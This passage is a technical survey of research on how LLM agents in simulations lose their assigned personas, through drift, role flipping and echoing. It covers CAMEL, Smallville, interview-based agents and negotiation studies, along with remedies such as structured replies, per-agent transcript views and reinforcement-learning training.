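They suspect the same cause explains why the agents rarely refuse anything, a fault that matters more for keeping a character intact. Other agents suggested that Isabella's party include a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. Neither fitted her character, but she rarely said no. When later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. This is persona drift, a gradual departure from the assigned persona as the conversation goes on. The memory system probably contributes, because every suggestion she accepts becomes a memory, and enough of these can outweigh the single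 paragraph that described her.

Agents sometimes give way only in part. In *Beyond Preset Identities* (2026), eight agents with environmentalist views partly accepted an economic argument but still favored the environment and still had a low opinion of the argument's source.

Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024), in *Cohesive Conversations*, examined 290 dialogues from one day in Smallville. The dialogues were all fluent and grammatical and could look flawless when read one at a time, but reading them together revealed repetition, contradictions and invented facts. Eddy reused other people's phrases after talking to them and kept changing what his composition was about. Jennifer Moore told John that she was not interested in politics, but John later told another neighbour that she was running for mayor. By the end of the day, talk of "collaboration" had spread to every agent.

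GPT-4 found consistency problems in 37.2% of the dialogues and factual problems in 24.5%, and both became more common later in the day. This fits the design, in which a listener can remember anything an agent says and repeat it to someone else.

Names can also cause errors. The agent Yuriko Yamamoto, asked about her neighbour Adam Smith, described him as the economist who wrote *Wealth of Nations*. An author can avoid this error by not naming characters after famous people.

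Chu and colleagues also tried to fix these problems by checking each message before it enters the conversation. Their program looks for near-duplicates of earlier messages, contradictions with what people have said before, and doubtful claims about third parties. A model then reviews the suspicious cases and rewrites the message if necessary. CAMEL's critic also judges messages before they enter the history, but it compares a few candidates with each other, whereas this check compares a message with the characters' past conversations. The check reduced consistency problems from 37.2% to 32.4% of dialogues and factual problems from 24.5% to 19.0%. These figures may understate the benefit because the researchers regenerated each dialogue separately and left the original memories in place, so an error corrected in one dialogue could still recur in later ones.

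Removing memories from the prompt improved the last tenth of the day's dialogues on most measures. Chu and colleagues suggest that memories tie the agents to the same topics. But the evidence is thin, because the drop in factual problems from 27.6% to 17.9% amounts to about three dialogues out of 29, and the checking program still had access to all the earlier conversations. Still, the result suggests that builders should test whether retrieved memories improve the dialogue before assuming that more of them will.

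The comparison system generated three versions of every message and had a model choose the best. This barely improved consistency, and because the chosen message almost never ended the conversation, the average length rose from 9.6 messages to 15.5, just below the cap of 16.

Fluent dialogue can also hide disagreement. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) paired agents whose preferences had been recorded and compared those preferences with how much the agents agreed in conversation. The conversations read naturally and suited the personas, but a reader could see the inconsistencies only by checking the conversations against the recorded preferences.

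### Agents built from interviews

A Smallville character starts from a paragraph that someone made up. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used real people's accounts of themselves instead. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. To simulate a person, they put the whole transcript into the prompt and told the model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) to imitate the speaker. They then compared the agent's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, with the person's own.

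| Information in the prompt | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| A short self-description by the person | 59.7% |
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| (The person's own answers two weeks later) | 79.5% |

Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 59.3%, so the self-written persona paragraphs in the first row gave the model almost no information about people's individual opinions. Agents built from demographic facts agreed more often with a simulation that had no information about the person (75%) than with the person (61%). The interview helped even in reduced form. Agents matched 67.1% of the answers with a random 80% of the transcript removed, and 68.7% with a bullet-point summary.

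The additional detail did not help predict decisions about money. Participants played five economic games with real payments, such as dividing a sum with a stranger. Agents with interviews and surveys predicted their choices no better than agents with demographic facts, and no better than guessing the average. The agents favoured the choice that earned the most more strongly than people did. For an author who wants a simulated customer to bargain like a particular person, this result matters more than the survey scores.

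These agents answered questions one at a time and never talked to each other, so the study does not show whether an interview protects a character from Isabella's problem. Other projects have extended the approach. *InterviewSim* (2026) builds agents from existing public interviews. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) gives simulated interviewees a bank of memories and six behavioural traits, then uses them to test AI interviewers. There is also a commercial market. Simile, a company co-founded by Joon Sung Park, the first author of the Smallville paper, raised $200 million to build AI "twins" of consumers for companies to survey (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*).

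### More agents, less conversation

Simulating 25 agents for two days cost Park and colleagues thousands of dollars and took several days, because every observation, plan and line of dialogue needed the language model. Larger simulations have cut back on this use of the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes AgentSociety, which puts more than 10,000 agents in a simulated city to study how they travel, work and spend, and controls their behaviour more strictly than Smallville did. OASIS, built on CAMEL, goes up to a million agents, but only some are active at once and not every action involves a language model. Such a system can show rumours spreading or opinions polarising, but it is poorly suited to simulating what Mei would say to John after a bad day.

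### An interviewer with a script and a clock

An AI agent conducted the long interviews with the 1,052 adults, and the group needed to control the course of these conversations. They gave the interviewer a variant of the Smallville design and added an ordered script with a time limit for each question.

The interviewer reads each scripted question word for word. After every answer, a model decides whether to ask a follow-up or move on. If someone says they enjoyed nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask about their favourite trails, but if they say they are a dentist, it goes on to the next question. The prompt for each new line contains the aim of the current question, short notes on what the person has said so far, and the last 5,000 characters of the transcript. The notes serve the same purpose as Smallville's reflections, and the script replaces the plan that the agent would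 otherwise write for itself.

On average, the interviewer asked 82 follow-up questions in addition to the 99 in its script, and people responded with about 6,500 words. In pilot tests, its transcripts were as useful for predicting people's answers as those of trained human interviewers who followed the same script.

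## Keeping each agent on its own side of the conversation

The interviewer's script determined in advance who asked the questions. When two agents talk freely, only their system prompts define their roles, and an agent can start speaking as the other participant. Role flipping in CAMEL and echoing by the hotel customer are examples. If a buyer or seller agent does this, it may also stop serving the interests its author gave it.

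### Counting flips in CAMEL's data

CAMEL's message format makes flips easy to count, because a program can search for "Instruction:" or "Solution:" in the wrong agent's messages. *Under the Surface*, a University of Minnesota paper, counted a flip when the AI user wrote "Solution:" without "Instruction:", or when the assistant wrote "Instruction:" without "Solution:". Messages with both words counted as normal, and messages with neither counted as interruptions. Many of the interruptions were apologies or empty praise.

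By this count, 2.94% of the conversations contained a flip. Flips rarely came early, and conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole set. The researchers conclude that the model struggles to keep its role as a conversation gets longer. The averages alone can't establish this, because a longer conversation has more chances to contain a flip, and the confusion after a flip may add messages.

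Interruptions are a better clue. They appeared in 26.12% of conversations, and 8.22% of those conversations also contained a flip. The implied flip rate in conversations without an interruption is only about 1%. When a conversation had both, the interruption came first 88.8% of the time.

In one example, an accountant (the AI user) was directing an actor who helped with financial records. After six normal messages, the accountant apologised for an error in the earlier messages and asked the actor to repeat the accountant's last instruction. The actor repeated it, and the accountant then wrote "Solution:" and copied the actor's earlier answer almost word for word. The actor replied, "Next request, please."

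A flip does not always last. In another conversation, a social media manager copied a zoologist's list of guest speakers, including the words "Based on my expertise". The zoologist went on to the next part of the task without waiting for an instruction, and the manager gave instructions again in its next message.

Flip rates also differed by up to ten times between the AI user's occupations, such as web developer and accountant, and differences in conversation length did not explain this. Each occupation had 500 conversations, which would include about 15 flips at the average rate, so the lowest rates must be based on very few flips.

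All the flips found came from the AI user. This is odd, because CAMEL's program most often ended AI Society conversations because the assistant gave instructions. The published transcripts may leave out the message that triggered the stop. If they do, the 2.94% figure excludes the most common kind of flip.

### Echoing between buyers and sellers

A word search can catch an agent taking the other participant's role only when agents label their messages. A hotel customer who says "I've saved that offer for you" is speaking like a hotel employee but uses no forbidden word. Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce therefore had GPT-4o read each conversation and report whether any message suited the other participant better and, if so, which was the first and who wrote it.

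Their agents booked hotel rooms, traded cars and bought industrial supplies. A separate test used medical consultations. The researchers paired 22 customer agents, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, with three seller agents, for a total of 66 configurations. Each agent had its own tools, and the two exchanged only messages.

The wide range of echoing rates, from 5% to 70%, comes from differences like these:

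| Customer agent's model | Conversations with echoing |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64–73% across the three trade settings |
| GPT-4o | 58% for cars, 25% for hotels, 17% for supplies |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% across the three trade settings |
| Llama-3.1-8B and 70B | 11.5% and 9.1% on average |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% across the three trade settings |

Reasoning made little difference. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that did not. The rate was 32.7% at low reasoning effort and 32.9% at high.

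Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which echoed least, started earlier, at around turns 3 and 4. The late onset may be partly due to the stage of the conversation rather than its length. By the eighth turn the agents are often confirming a deal, which is the hotel agent's job. In one conversation, the hotel agent confirmed a reservation for a Mr. Smith, and the customer agent, which was booking under that name, answered "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" and said that the hotel looked forward to welcoming him. They had already agreed on the price, so the slip did not change what the customer paid.

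Slipping out of its role can even get an agent a better deal. An agent playing a car dealer offered a Toyota for $35,500 and asked for another $500 to add a backup camera. The customer agent replied as if it were the dealer, offering to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer agent called this a great deal and started the paperwork, so the customer agent saved $1,000 by abandoning its role. The earlier customer agent stayed in its role and haggled its way to a worse deal.

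In the supplies setting, a sales agent said its catalogue had no specific details on a type of lithium-ion battery. The customer agent, running on OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort, then wrote a formal proposal, as if it were the supplier, to sell 100,000 of the batteries at $3.20 each. As with CAMEL's interruptions, the agent switched sides just after its partner had failed to do its job.

Echoing was much less common in the medical consultations. It appeared only with GPT-5 (2%), the Gemini-2.5 models (15–18%) and Llama-3.1-8B (30%). One patient agent told its doctor that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like" and then interpreted its own blood pressure. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the clear difference in authority between doctor and patient helps the agents stay in their roles.

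The study's design exaggerates how much more often customers echoed than sellers did. The researchers chose three models to play the seller, partly because those models rarely echoed, but had all 22 play the customer, including the ones that echoed most.

### How reliable the echoing rates are

To check GPT-4o's judgments, Shekkizhar and colleagues had people review 150 conversations without seeing its verdicts. GPT-4o and the reviewers agreed on 91.1% of them. GPT-4o flagged 95.1% of the conversations in which reviewers saw echoing, and reviewers saw echoing in 86.7% of the conversations it flagged.

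The measured rate of echoing still depends heavily on the judge. On a sample where GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% of conversations, three other models found it in 38.3%, 40.9% and 46.2%. Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that their rates may be too low. But their human reviewers thought that GPT-4o missed few cases and flagged slightly too many, so the other judges probably raised more false alarms. Comparisons between models under one judge are more reliable than any single rate.

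The judge read only completed conversations, so the study can't show whether echoing makes a deal more likely to fall through.

### Prompts, reminders and structured replies

Before strengthening an agent's persona, an author should check that the model receives it on every call. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) traces a failure in a long-running agent assigned the persona Paul. The software supplied the persona only on the first turn. After that, the model received the conversation history under a generic system prompt, and the history was not enough to preserve the persona. When asked who it was, the model could answer "Claude 'Paul' is the bot name."

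The easiest remedy is to word the prompt more firmly. Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three versions. The shortest gave the agent only a role. The second added that the agent needed accommodation and wanted the best value. The longest also said that the agent represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Firmer wording helped some models a little, but Gemini-2.5-Flash stayed between 64% and 73% with all three.

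The researchers take this as evidence of a limitation in the models, but their prompts may have caused some of the trouble. The shortest hotel version calls the model "a customer agent", which could also mean someone who works in customer service. The instructions below it mention a commission and include the line "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which would suit a hotel clerk better than a guest. The researchers changed only the opening lines between versions, so these instructions stayed in all three. A prompt writer can avoid this by checking that every line fits the role the model is meant to play.

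Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried repeating the identity every few turns. Their program added a heading about reasserting the agent's identity, followed by the identity itself, to the agent's latest message in its own history. This disrupted the conversation, as the model began copying the heading into its replies, where the partner could read it. One customer agent wrote that it had saved the booking details, asked whether it could help with anything else, and added a reminder that it was a customer agent.

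This failure probably has more to do with where the reminder was placed than with the use of a reminder. A model continues the patterns in its context, and here its own earlier messages seemed to end with a heading. A reminder can also go into the instructions that accompany each call, where it does not look like something the agent said. The user simulator in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a platform for testing how AI systems affect people, runs on Claude Sonnet 5 and receives reminders this way in each call. The platform also caps conversations at six turns, which is earlier than echoing usually began in the trade conversations. However, the developers chose the model because experts rated its behaviour as realistic, which is closer to believability than to control.

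A structured reply worked better than reminders in the echoing study. Shekkizhar and colleagues required each reply to have two fields, a short description of the agent's role and then the message. In the invented hotel conversation, the customer agent might first write "guest looking for a room on Thursday, limit $200" and then its answer to the clerk. The program passes on only the message, so the limit stays private. The model has to state its role just before writing the message, so the role description is the most recent text when the message begins.

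With structured replies, echoing fell to about 9%. The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it was tested only on GPT models and Claude Sonnet 4. The Gemini-2.5 models could not combine tools with structured output, so they were left out, and Gemini-2.5-Flash had the highest echoing rates. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 already had low rates without structured replies. It is still an easy change to make, and the ImpactBench simulator uses a similar one, with a field for planning before the field for the message.

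### Giving each agent its own view of the transcript

Luo and Laban changed what the agents read instead of what they write. Their method, egocentric context projection, keeps one neutral record of the conversation and translates it for each agent before that agent speaks. The record at turn t is a list of entries, each with a speaker s and the words c:

Hₜ = (u₁, …, uₜ), where uₖ = (sₖ, cₖ)

The program then builds a view of this record for agent i:

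Cₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ = Ψᵢ(Hₜ) = ((φᵢ(s₁), c₁), …, (φᵢ(sₜ), cₜ))

Here Ψᵢ is the projection for agent i, and φᵢ replaces each speaker's name with SELF if agent i spoke and with PARTNER if the other agent did. The words and their order stay the same. Agent i generates its next message from the relabeled conversation.

For the opening of the invented hotel conversation, the two views look like this:

| What the message contains | Speaker in the record | Customer agent's view | Hotel agent's view |
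|---|---|---|---|
| A request for a room on Thursday | Customer | SELF | PARTNER |
| An offer of the suite at $240 | Hotel | PARTNER | SELF |
| An objection that this is too much | Customer | SELF | PARTNER |

Suppose both agents read one shared transcript that labels the customer's lines "user" and the hotel clerk's lines "assistant". This works for the hotel agent, which writes its replies as "assistant". But the customer agent also writes its replies as "assistant", so the natural continuation is another line from the clerk.

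Luo and Laban compared the projection with a shared, role-labelled transcript. They ran conversations between a client seeking help and a responder, using 50 personas with three conversations each and at most 20 messages per conversation. People then read a sample of 50 conversations from each pairing that used the shared transcript. They found echoing at these rates:

| Client's model | Responder: GPT-4o-mini | Responder: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Responder: Qwen-Plus |
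|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

With the projection, people found no echoing in any of the nine pairings. In one shared-transcript conversation, a client overwhelmed by financial planning used its second message to ask the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Later the client offered the responder emotional support, and the responder thanked it.

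An automatic judge, Qwen-max, still flagged echoing in between 3% and 24% of the conversations that used the projection, and people rejected all of those verdicts. For a DeepSeek client with a GPT-4o-mini responder, the echoing rate measured by the judge rose from 4% to 7% with the projection, which would have made the projection look harmful if people hadn't checked. Anyone testing a remedy with a model as judge should have people read some of the conversations with and without the remedy.

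### Measuring drift with probe questions

Echoing is judged yes or no, and an agent can move away from its instructions without taking over its partner's side of the conversation. Luo and Laban therefore also measured persona drift. They asked the client agent what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it at this stage of life. The program asked these questions before the conversation and again at set turns. Each time it used a separate call that included the history so far, so the questions never entered the conversation itself.

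A model turns each answer into an embedding, and the drift at turn t is

driftₜ = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E is the embedding. The value is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it can in principle reach 2. The projection changed drift by these amounts, with negative numbers meaning less drift:

| Question about | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen-Plus |
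|---|---|---|---|
| Values | −0.024 | −0.036 | −0.032 |
| Coping with stress | −0.042 | −0.031 | −0.032 |
| Motivation | −0.031 | −0.006 | −0.008 |

Every difference except DeepSeek's on motivation was statistically significant. The largest was three quarters of a standard deviation, and several were under half. The projection helped far more with echoing than with drift. This fits its design, which shows an agent who said what but adds nothing about the agent's character.

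The measure is easy to add to a simulation because it needs no human readers, but it only compares what an agent says about itself at two moments, so it can miss actions that contradict the description. A customer agent could describe itself as thrifty both times and still take the suite. The measure also counts any change as drift, even one that the conversation justifies.

### Labels, training or length

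The projection does not fully solve the problem, because the agents in the echoing study already had something like it. In the published code of Shekkizhar and colleagues, each agent keeps its own history, with its own words labeled "assistant", as in the two message lists of the hotel example that opened this report. The customer agents still echoed in up to 70% of conversations. Luo and Laban's result is best read as a warning against using a shared transcript, a mistake that is easy to make and to fix. It does not show that correct labels are enough for two agents with opposed interests.

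Other work also suggests that labels have a real but limited effect. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) put the same wrong calculation, 5 × 16 = 96, under different role labels and found that the label changed how readily models pointed out the error. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends more on the style of the text than on its label. This may be especially a problem in simulations, because two chat models both tend to write like assistants. If so, giving the customer and the clerk clearly different ways of writing could help keep them apart, though none of these studies tested that.

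Assistant training explains the direction of most failures. A customer who echoes usually starts providing a service, as does a patient who starts to diagnose. The best evidence comes from training models for the other role. Naous and colleagues found that models trained on the users' side of real chats kept the user's role in 91–98% of trials, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. A simulated customer with a budget also shouldn't be as flexible as a good assistant when a conversation moves elsewhere. When the other side suggested a different topic, their larger user model held on to its question in 94.65% of trials and GPT-4o in 70.95%.

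Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the same tendency inside the model Qwen 3.5 9B. They had the model reflect on 720 real chats, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's, and took the difference in its average internal activity as a "user" direction. Most assistant traits, such as being accommodating and cooperative, pointed the opposite way. When the researchers pushed the model along the user direction, a request for help with flat-pack furniture became shorter and plainer.

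Stronger steering turned the simulated users into caricatures. In simulated maths tutoring, the strongly steered model expressed doubt in 57.2% of its messages, compared with 33.7% for real students. Steering also blurred the differences between individual students. Adding a detailed description of the student to the prompt, along with the length of the real messages, raised the resemblance to real students from 2.61 to 3.50 on a five-point scale, while steering alone raised it to 2.73.

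Assistant training cannot explain everything, however. The Llama models in the echoing study also had assistant training, but they echoed much less than Gemini-2.5-Flash. And a CAMEL assistant that starts giving orders is moving away from the assistant's role.

In 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, Jeong and colleagues found that the model's activity along the user direction weakened as turns accumulated. This agrees with the late onset of echoing and with the long conversations in which CAMEL's agents flipped. But agents can also lose their roles early. In the trials of Naous and colleagues, GPT-4o usually abandoned the user's role in its second message, as soon as the other side claimed not to know the answer. The interruptions in CAMEL and the battery seller with no details to offer are similar cases. A partner that stops doing its job may be a stronger trigger than the number of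 turns, and an author can test for this by making one agent fail on purpose.

### Newer models and costlier remedies

The newest models in the echoing study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so its rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Related tests on newer models suggest that the two sides of a conversation are still unequal. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test, 12 of 13 models gained more from a deal as the seller than as the buyer, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the widest gap. This does not mean that the buyers forgot their role. The models with the widest gaps also named the highest opening prices as sellers, and sellers closed slightly fewer deals. Still, when an author runs the same model on both sides, one side may have an advantage.

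Builders can also check each message before the partner sees it. In *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a system that uses simulated users to test whether chatbots keep to their assigned roles, a monitor revised 16% of the simulated users' messages. Human annotators then judged that the users kept to their own roles acceptably in 95.3% of cases. Even a recent simulator seems to benefit from such a check, though some of the revisions may have fixed problems other than a user slipping out of its role.

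The remedy that takes the most computing is to train a model for the part, as Naous and colleagues did. Training their larger model took 227 hours on four graphics processors. It stayed in the user's role better than any prompted assistant they tried, but it was harder to control in another way. When it played a user with a programming or maths task, it often added demands that were not in the task, such as a particular name for a function. By their measure, the rate was 43.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. Real users do make such demands, so the simulated user is more lifelike, but an author who needs the customer to ask for exactly what the specification lists would be better off with the prompted model and a check on its role.

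## Keeping a character the same over a long conversation

An agent playing a hotel guest can remain a guest in every message and still stop acting like the thrifty retired teacher its author described. It might mention a job at a law firm or stop caring about the price. Echoing, where an agent takes on its partner's role, is often visible in a single line, because a guest should not be offering rooms. A change of character is harder to spot because a lawyer is also a believable hotel guest, so the author has to compare the line with something else, such as the character description.

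### Three comparisons

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make three such comparisons in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. A judge model J returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they conflict. P is the agent's description, and r₁ to r_T are the agent's lines.

description score = (1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

history score = (1/(T−1)) Σₜ minᵢ﹤ₜ J(rᵢ, rₜ), for t from 2 to T

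probe score = (1/(TK)) Σₜ Σₖ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

The description score is the share of lines that fit the persona. The history score is the share that fit everything the agent said earlier. Because it uses a minimum, one conflict is enough to fail a line. For the probe score, a model writes K = 5 multiple-choice questions from the description, with correct answers aₖ. The program asks the agent these questions in separate calls, as Luo and Laban did, and checks its answers âₜₖ against aₖ.

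Suppose the retired teacher writes four lines to the hotel. She asks for a room, says her law firm sends her to town every month, adds that the firm pays, and asks about breakfast. The two lines about the firm contradict her description, so the description score is 2/4 = 0.5. The history score is 3/3 = 1, because no line contradicts another.

| Comparison | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
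| Line and description | The law firm | A line that looks harmless alone but continues a false story |
| Line and earlier lines | Retired in one message, at work in a later one | A false story that the agent sticks to |
| Probe answers and description | A changed belief that no single line gives away | A false story told by an agent that can still recite its description |

An example from Abdulhai and colleagues shows the weakness of judging lines in isolation. A character named Ethan is described as a sustainability coordinator at a Wisconsin brewery who grew up nearby. In his first line, he says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works for a search-and-rescue charity. The judge failed that line and the next one, about a cliff rescue. It passed the other three, in which he discusses how he joined the charity and what it does, because they suit a man who cares about nature and community.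 Ethan scored 0.6, although almost the entire conversation was about a job that contradicts his description.

An agent can answer a probe question correctly whatever it has been saying, because the program includes the character description in the prompt. *PICon* (2026) therefore uses chains of connected questions, which force an agent to reason from its own earlier answers. It also checks factual claims against the real world and repeats questions to see whether the answers change. It tested eight persona agents alongside 63 people, and none of the agents did well on all three kinds of consistency.

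### A speaker that agrees only with itself

Abdulhai and colleagues had small open models play a person getting to know someone online, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient in therapy. These are some of the average scores:

| Character | Model | Description | History | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.619 | 0.992 | 0.752 |
| Chat partner | Mistral-7B | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.793 |
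| Student | Gemma-2-2B | 0.511 | 0.928 | 0.870 |
| Patient | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.779 |
| Patient | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.639 | 0.891 | 0.771 |
| Patient | Qwen3-32B | 0.459 | 0.892 | 0.767 |

In the first row, nearly four lines in ten conflicted with the description, but fewer than one in a hundred conflicted with what the speaker had already said, so someone who read only the transcript would find the speaker almost perfectly consistent.

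Larger models stayed in character as the chat partner, where Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.974 for consistency with the description, but not as the patient. Simulated patients tend to recover within a few turns. The researchers suspect that training on human ratings makes models too positive to keep playing someone who is depressed. The two larger models' scores come from a sample of only 30 conversations.

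Longer conversations do not always make a character less consistent, either. When Llama-3.1-8B played a patient, its score fell from 0.738 in conversations of 10 lines to 0.571 in conversations of 60. When it played a chat partner, its score rose from 0.488 to 0.714 over the same lengths. Ethan's case suggests why, since he had the wrong life story from his first line and so had little consistency to lose.

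The scores also depend on the judge, Llama-3.1-70B. Abdulhai and colleagues report that its verdicts matched people's 80% of the time on average, while people matched each other 73% of the time. For probe questions in open chat, however, the judge agreed with people only 49.6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

Some of the judge's published verdicts are plainly wrong. One student's description was about learning through real-world scenarios. The judge marked a line about Napoleon as consistent with it, but its explanation described the line as contradicting an emphasis on charismatic leadership, which the description never mentions. In another conversation, the student's message also included the teacher's answer, and the judge passed that too. An author therefore needs a separate check for role flipping.

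### More than a hundred rounds

These conversations all involved a second agent, which might have caused some of the drift. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) removed that influence by taking the other side's lines from a fixed list. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues an interviewer asked the character about itself, and in others users asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon.

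The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the test questions at each one, because generating a new long dialogue for every question would have been too expensive. They could then compare a model's answers to the same question after different amounts of conversation.

Fidelity to the character declined in both kinds of dialogue, but much sooner in those made up of requests for help, where it was significantly below its starting level by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, it fell significantly below its starting level only in the last rounds.

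As the models lost their characters, they went back to their default style rather than becoming erratic. Each character had word patterns that distinguished it from the same model without a persona, such as "Magnificent" for the boastful hunter Gaston. By the last round, the number of distinguishing patterns had fallen by 41%. After 102 rounds of interview, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about crack cocaine by calling itself a safe and helpful AI assistant.

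Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the characters faded because the growing history diluted the influence of the character description. The description cannot have dropped out of context, because it stayed in the system prompt throughout and even the longest dialogue, at about 110,000 tokens, filled less than half of its model's context window. In the interview dialogues, the models also got better at general tasks as their characters faded, so a test of answer quality alone would have made the change look like an improvement.

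*ANIMASK* (2026) found much steadier characters. Six models replayed whole stories, and with an explicit persona their scores for knowledge, relationships and traits averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 and typically did not decline. Without one, the models had to infer the character from the story so far, and they moved away from it as the transcript grew. The characters may have lasted because a story, like an interview, keeps bringing up the character's own life. The hotel customer is harder to keep consistent because a negotiation gives her few reasons to mention that she used to teach.

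Studies disagree on whether larger models keep their characters better. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that they do, though even the largest lost some fidelity. An earlier paper, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. Pairs of agents from nine models discussed 36 personal themes, such as regrets and friendship, and answered 14 psychological questionnaires after themes 12, 24 and 36. The larger models' answers changed more.

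The two studies measured different things. Choi and colleagues gave the models no persona in this comparison, so they measured whether a model's answers changed at all. Small models often declined to discuss their feelings on the grounds that they were AI, which kept their answers stable. Larger models made up memories and inner lives, the same kind of invention as Ethan's rescue career, and then adapted their answers to fit.

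Personas consistently helped only one of the two models in a further test by Choi and colleagues. Llama 3.1 405B kept 7 of the measured traits stable without a persona and 10 or 16 with one, depending on the kind of persona. GPT-4o kept 5 stable without a persona and 2 or 6 with one.

### Partners and groups

A conversation partner can also change a character. In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents debate topics such as nuclear energy. Each agent's system prompt set its agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism to high or low. The researchers then used a program that counts types of words to infer each agent's ratings.

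For GPT-4o's agreeableness, this worked 68% of the time when its partner was GPT-4o-mini and 65% when it was Llama-3.3-70B. With a DeepSeek model as the partner, accuracy fell to 52%, barely better than guessing between high and low. The DeepSeek model had trouble following the debate instructions, so the result may reflect its confusion more than its persuasiveness. Accuracy for openness did not exceed 51% in any pairing.

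Other models also disagreed about some traits. When five models inferred the speakers' traits from the debates, their agreement on extraversion ranged from 0.10 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bare labels such as "Extraversion: Low" may give an agent too little to act on in a debate about energy policy, and leave a judge with too little evidence of the trait.

Group conversations add pressure to conform. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024), five GPT-3.5 agents with different nationalities answered a question about international relations privately, discussed it, and answered privately again. Even when all five had agreed from the start, 14.5% of agents changed their answers after a debate, which gives a rough baseline for how often answers change without initial disagreement. Among agents who had been alone in their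 opinion, 46% changed their answers, and 88% of those adopted the group's final answer.

In the classic human experiments on conformity, having one ally makes it much easier to resist a majority. An ally made almost no difference to these agents, and 43.5% of those in a minority of two changed their answers. Agents who opened a discussion sometimes changed their position before anyone else had spoken, when they had been told only who was taking part. Baltaji and colleagues suggest that the other participants' opinions are part of the text a model continues, so each opinion influences the model roughly in proportion to how often it appears.

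Telling agents to defend their own views instead of collaborating helped a little. In debates, 46% of lone dissenters changed their answers, compared with 51% in collaboration. Agents also claimed the wrong nationality about once in every 200 messages when collaborating, and far less often when debating. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that conformity among models also depends on how long they interact and how large the majority is, and that fuller personas and a reflection step showed promise for reducing it. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the experiment's design is still useful. An author who asks each agent for its opinion in private, before and after a group conversation, can tell whether it changed its mind or only stopped voicing its disagreement.

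### Training a model to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues used the description score for training as well as testing. They trained the simulated person and kept the chat partner, teacher or therapist fixed. Developers normally do the reverse, training an assistant to talk to a fixed simulated user.

They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate about 39,000 lines of dialogue that three models had generated. They then used reinforcement learning. The model held new conversations, and at every turn the judge compared its line with its description and returned a reward between 0 and 1. An algorithm called PPO adjusted the model in small steps to make lines with higher rewards more likely. The model received the whole conversation so far at each turn, so it could learn to stay in character late in a conversation as well as early.

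The researchers compared this with prompting, with imitation alone, and with KTO, a cheaper method that learns from existing lines labelled good or bad. The description scores were:

| Method | Chat partner | Student | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.619 | 0.824 | 0.657 |
| Imitation only | 0.980 | 0.826 | 0.561 |
| Imitation, then KTO | 0.968 | 0.585 | 0.339 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.904 |

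PPO raised the scores by 58.5% for the chat partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. The number of lines that conflict with the description fell by 95%, 97% and 72%, respectively. At 60 lines, the trained patient still scored 0.877, compared with 0.571 for the prompted one.

For the chat partner, though, imitation alone produced nearly all of the improvement. It took about half an hour of computing, while PPO took ten hours on at least three high-end graphics processors, one for the model and two for the judge. The therapy patient is the case that justifies PPO's extra computing, because both of the methods that need less gave worse results than a prompt did.

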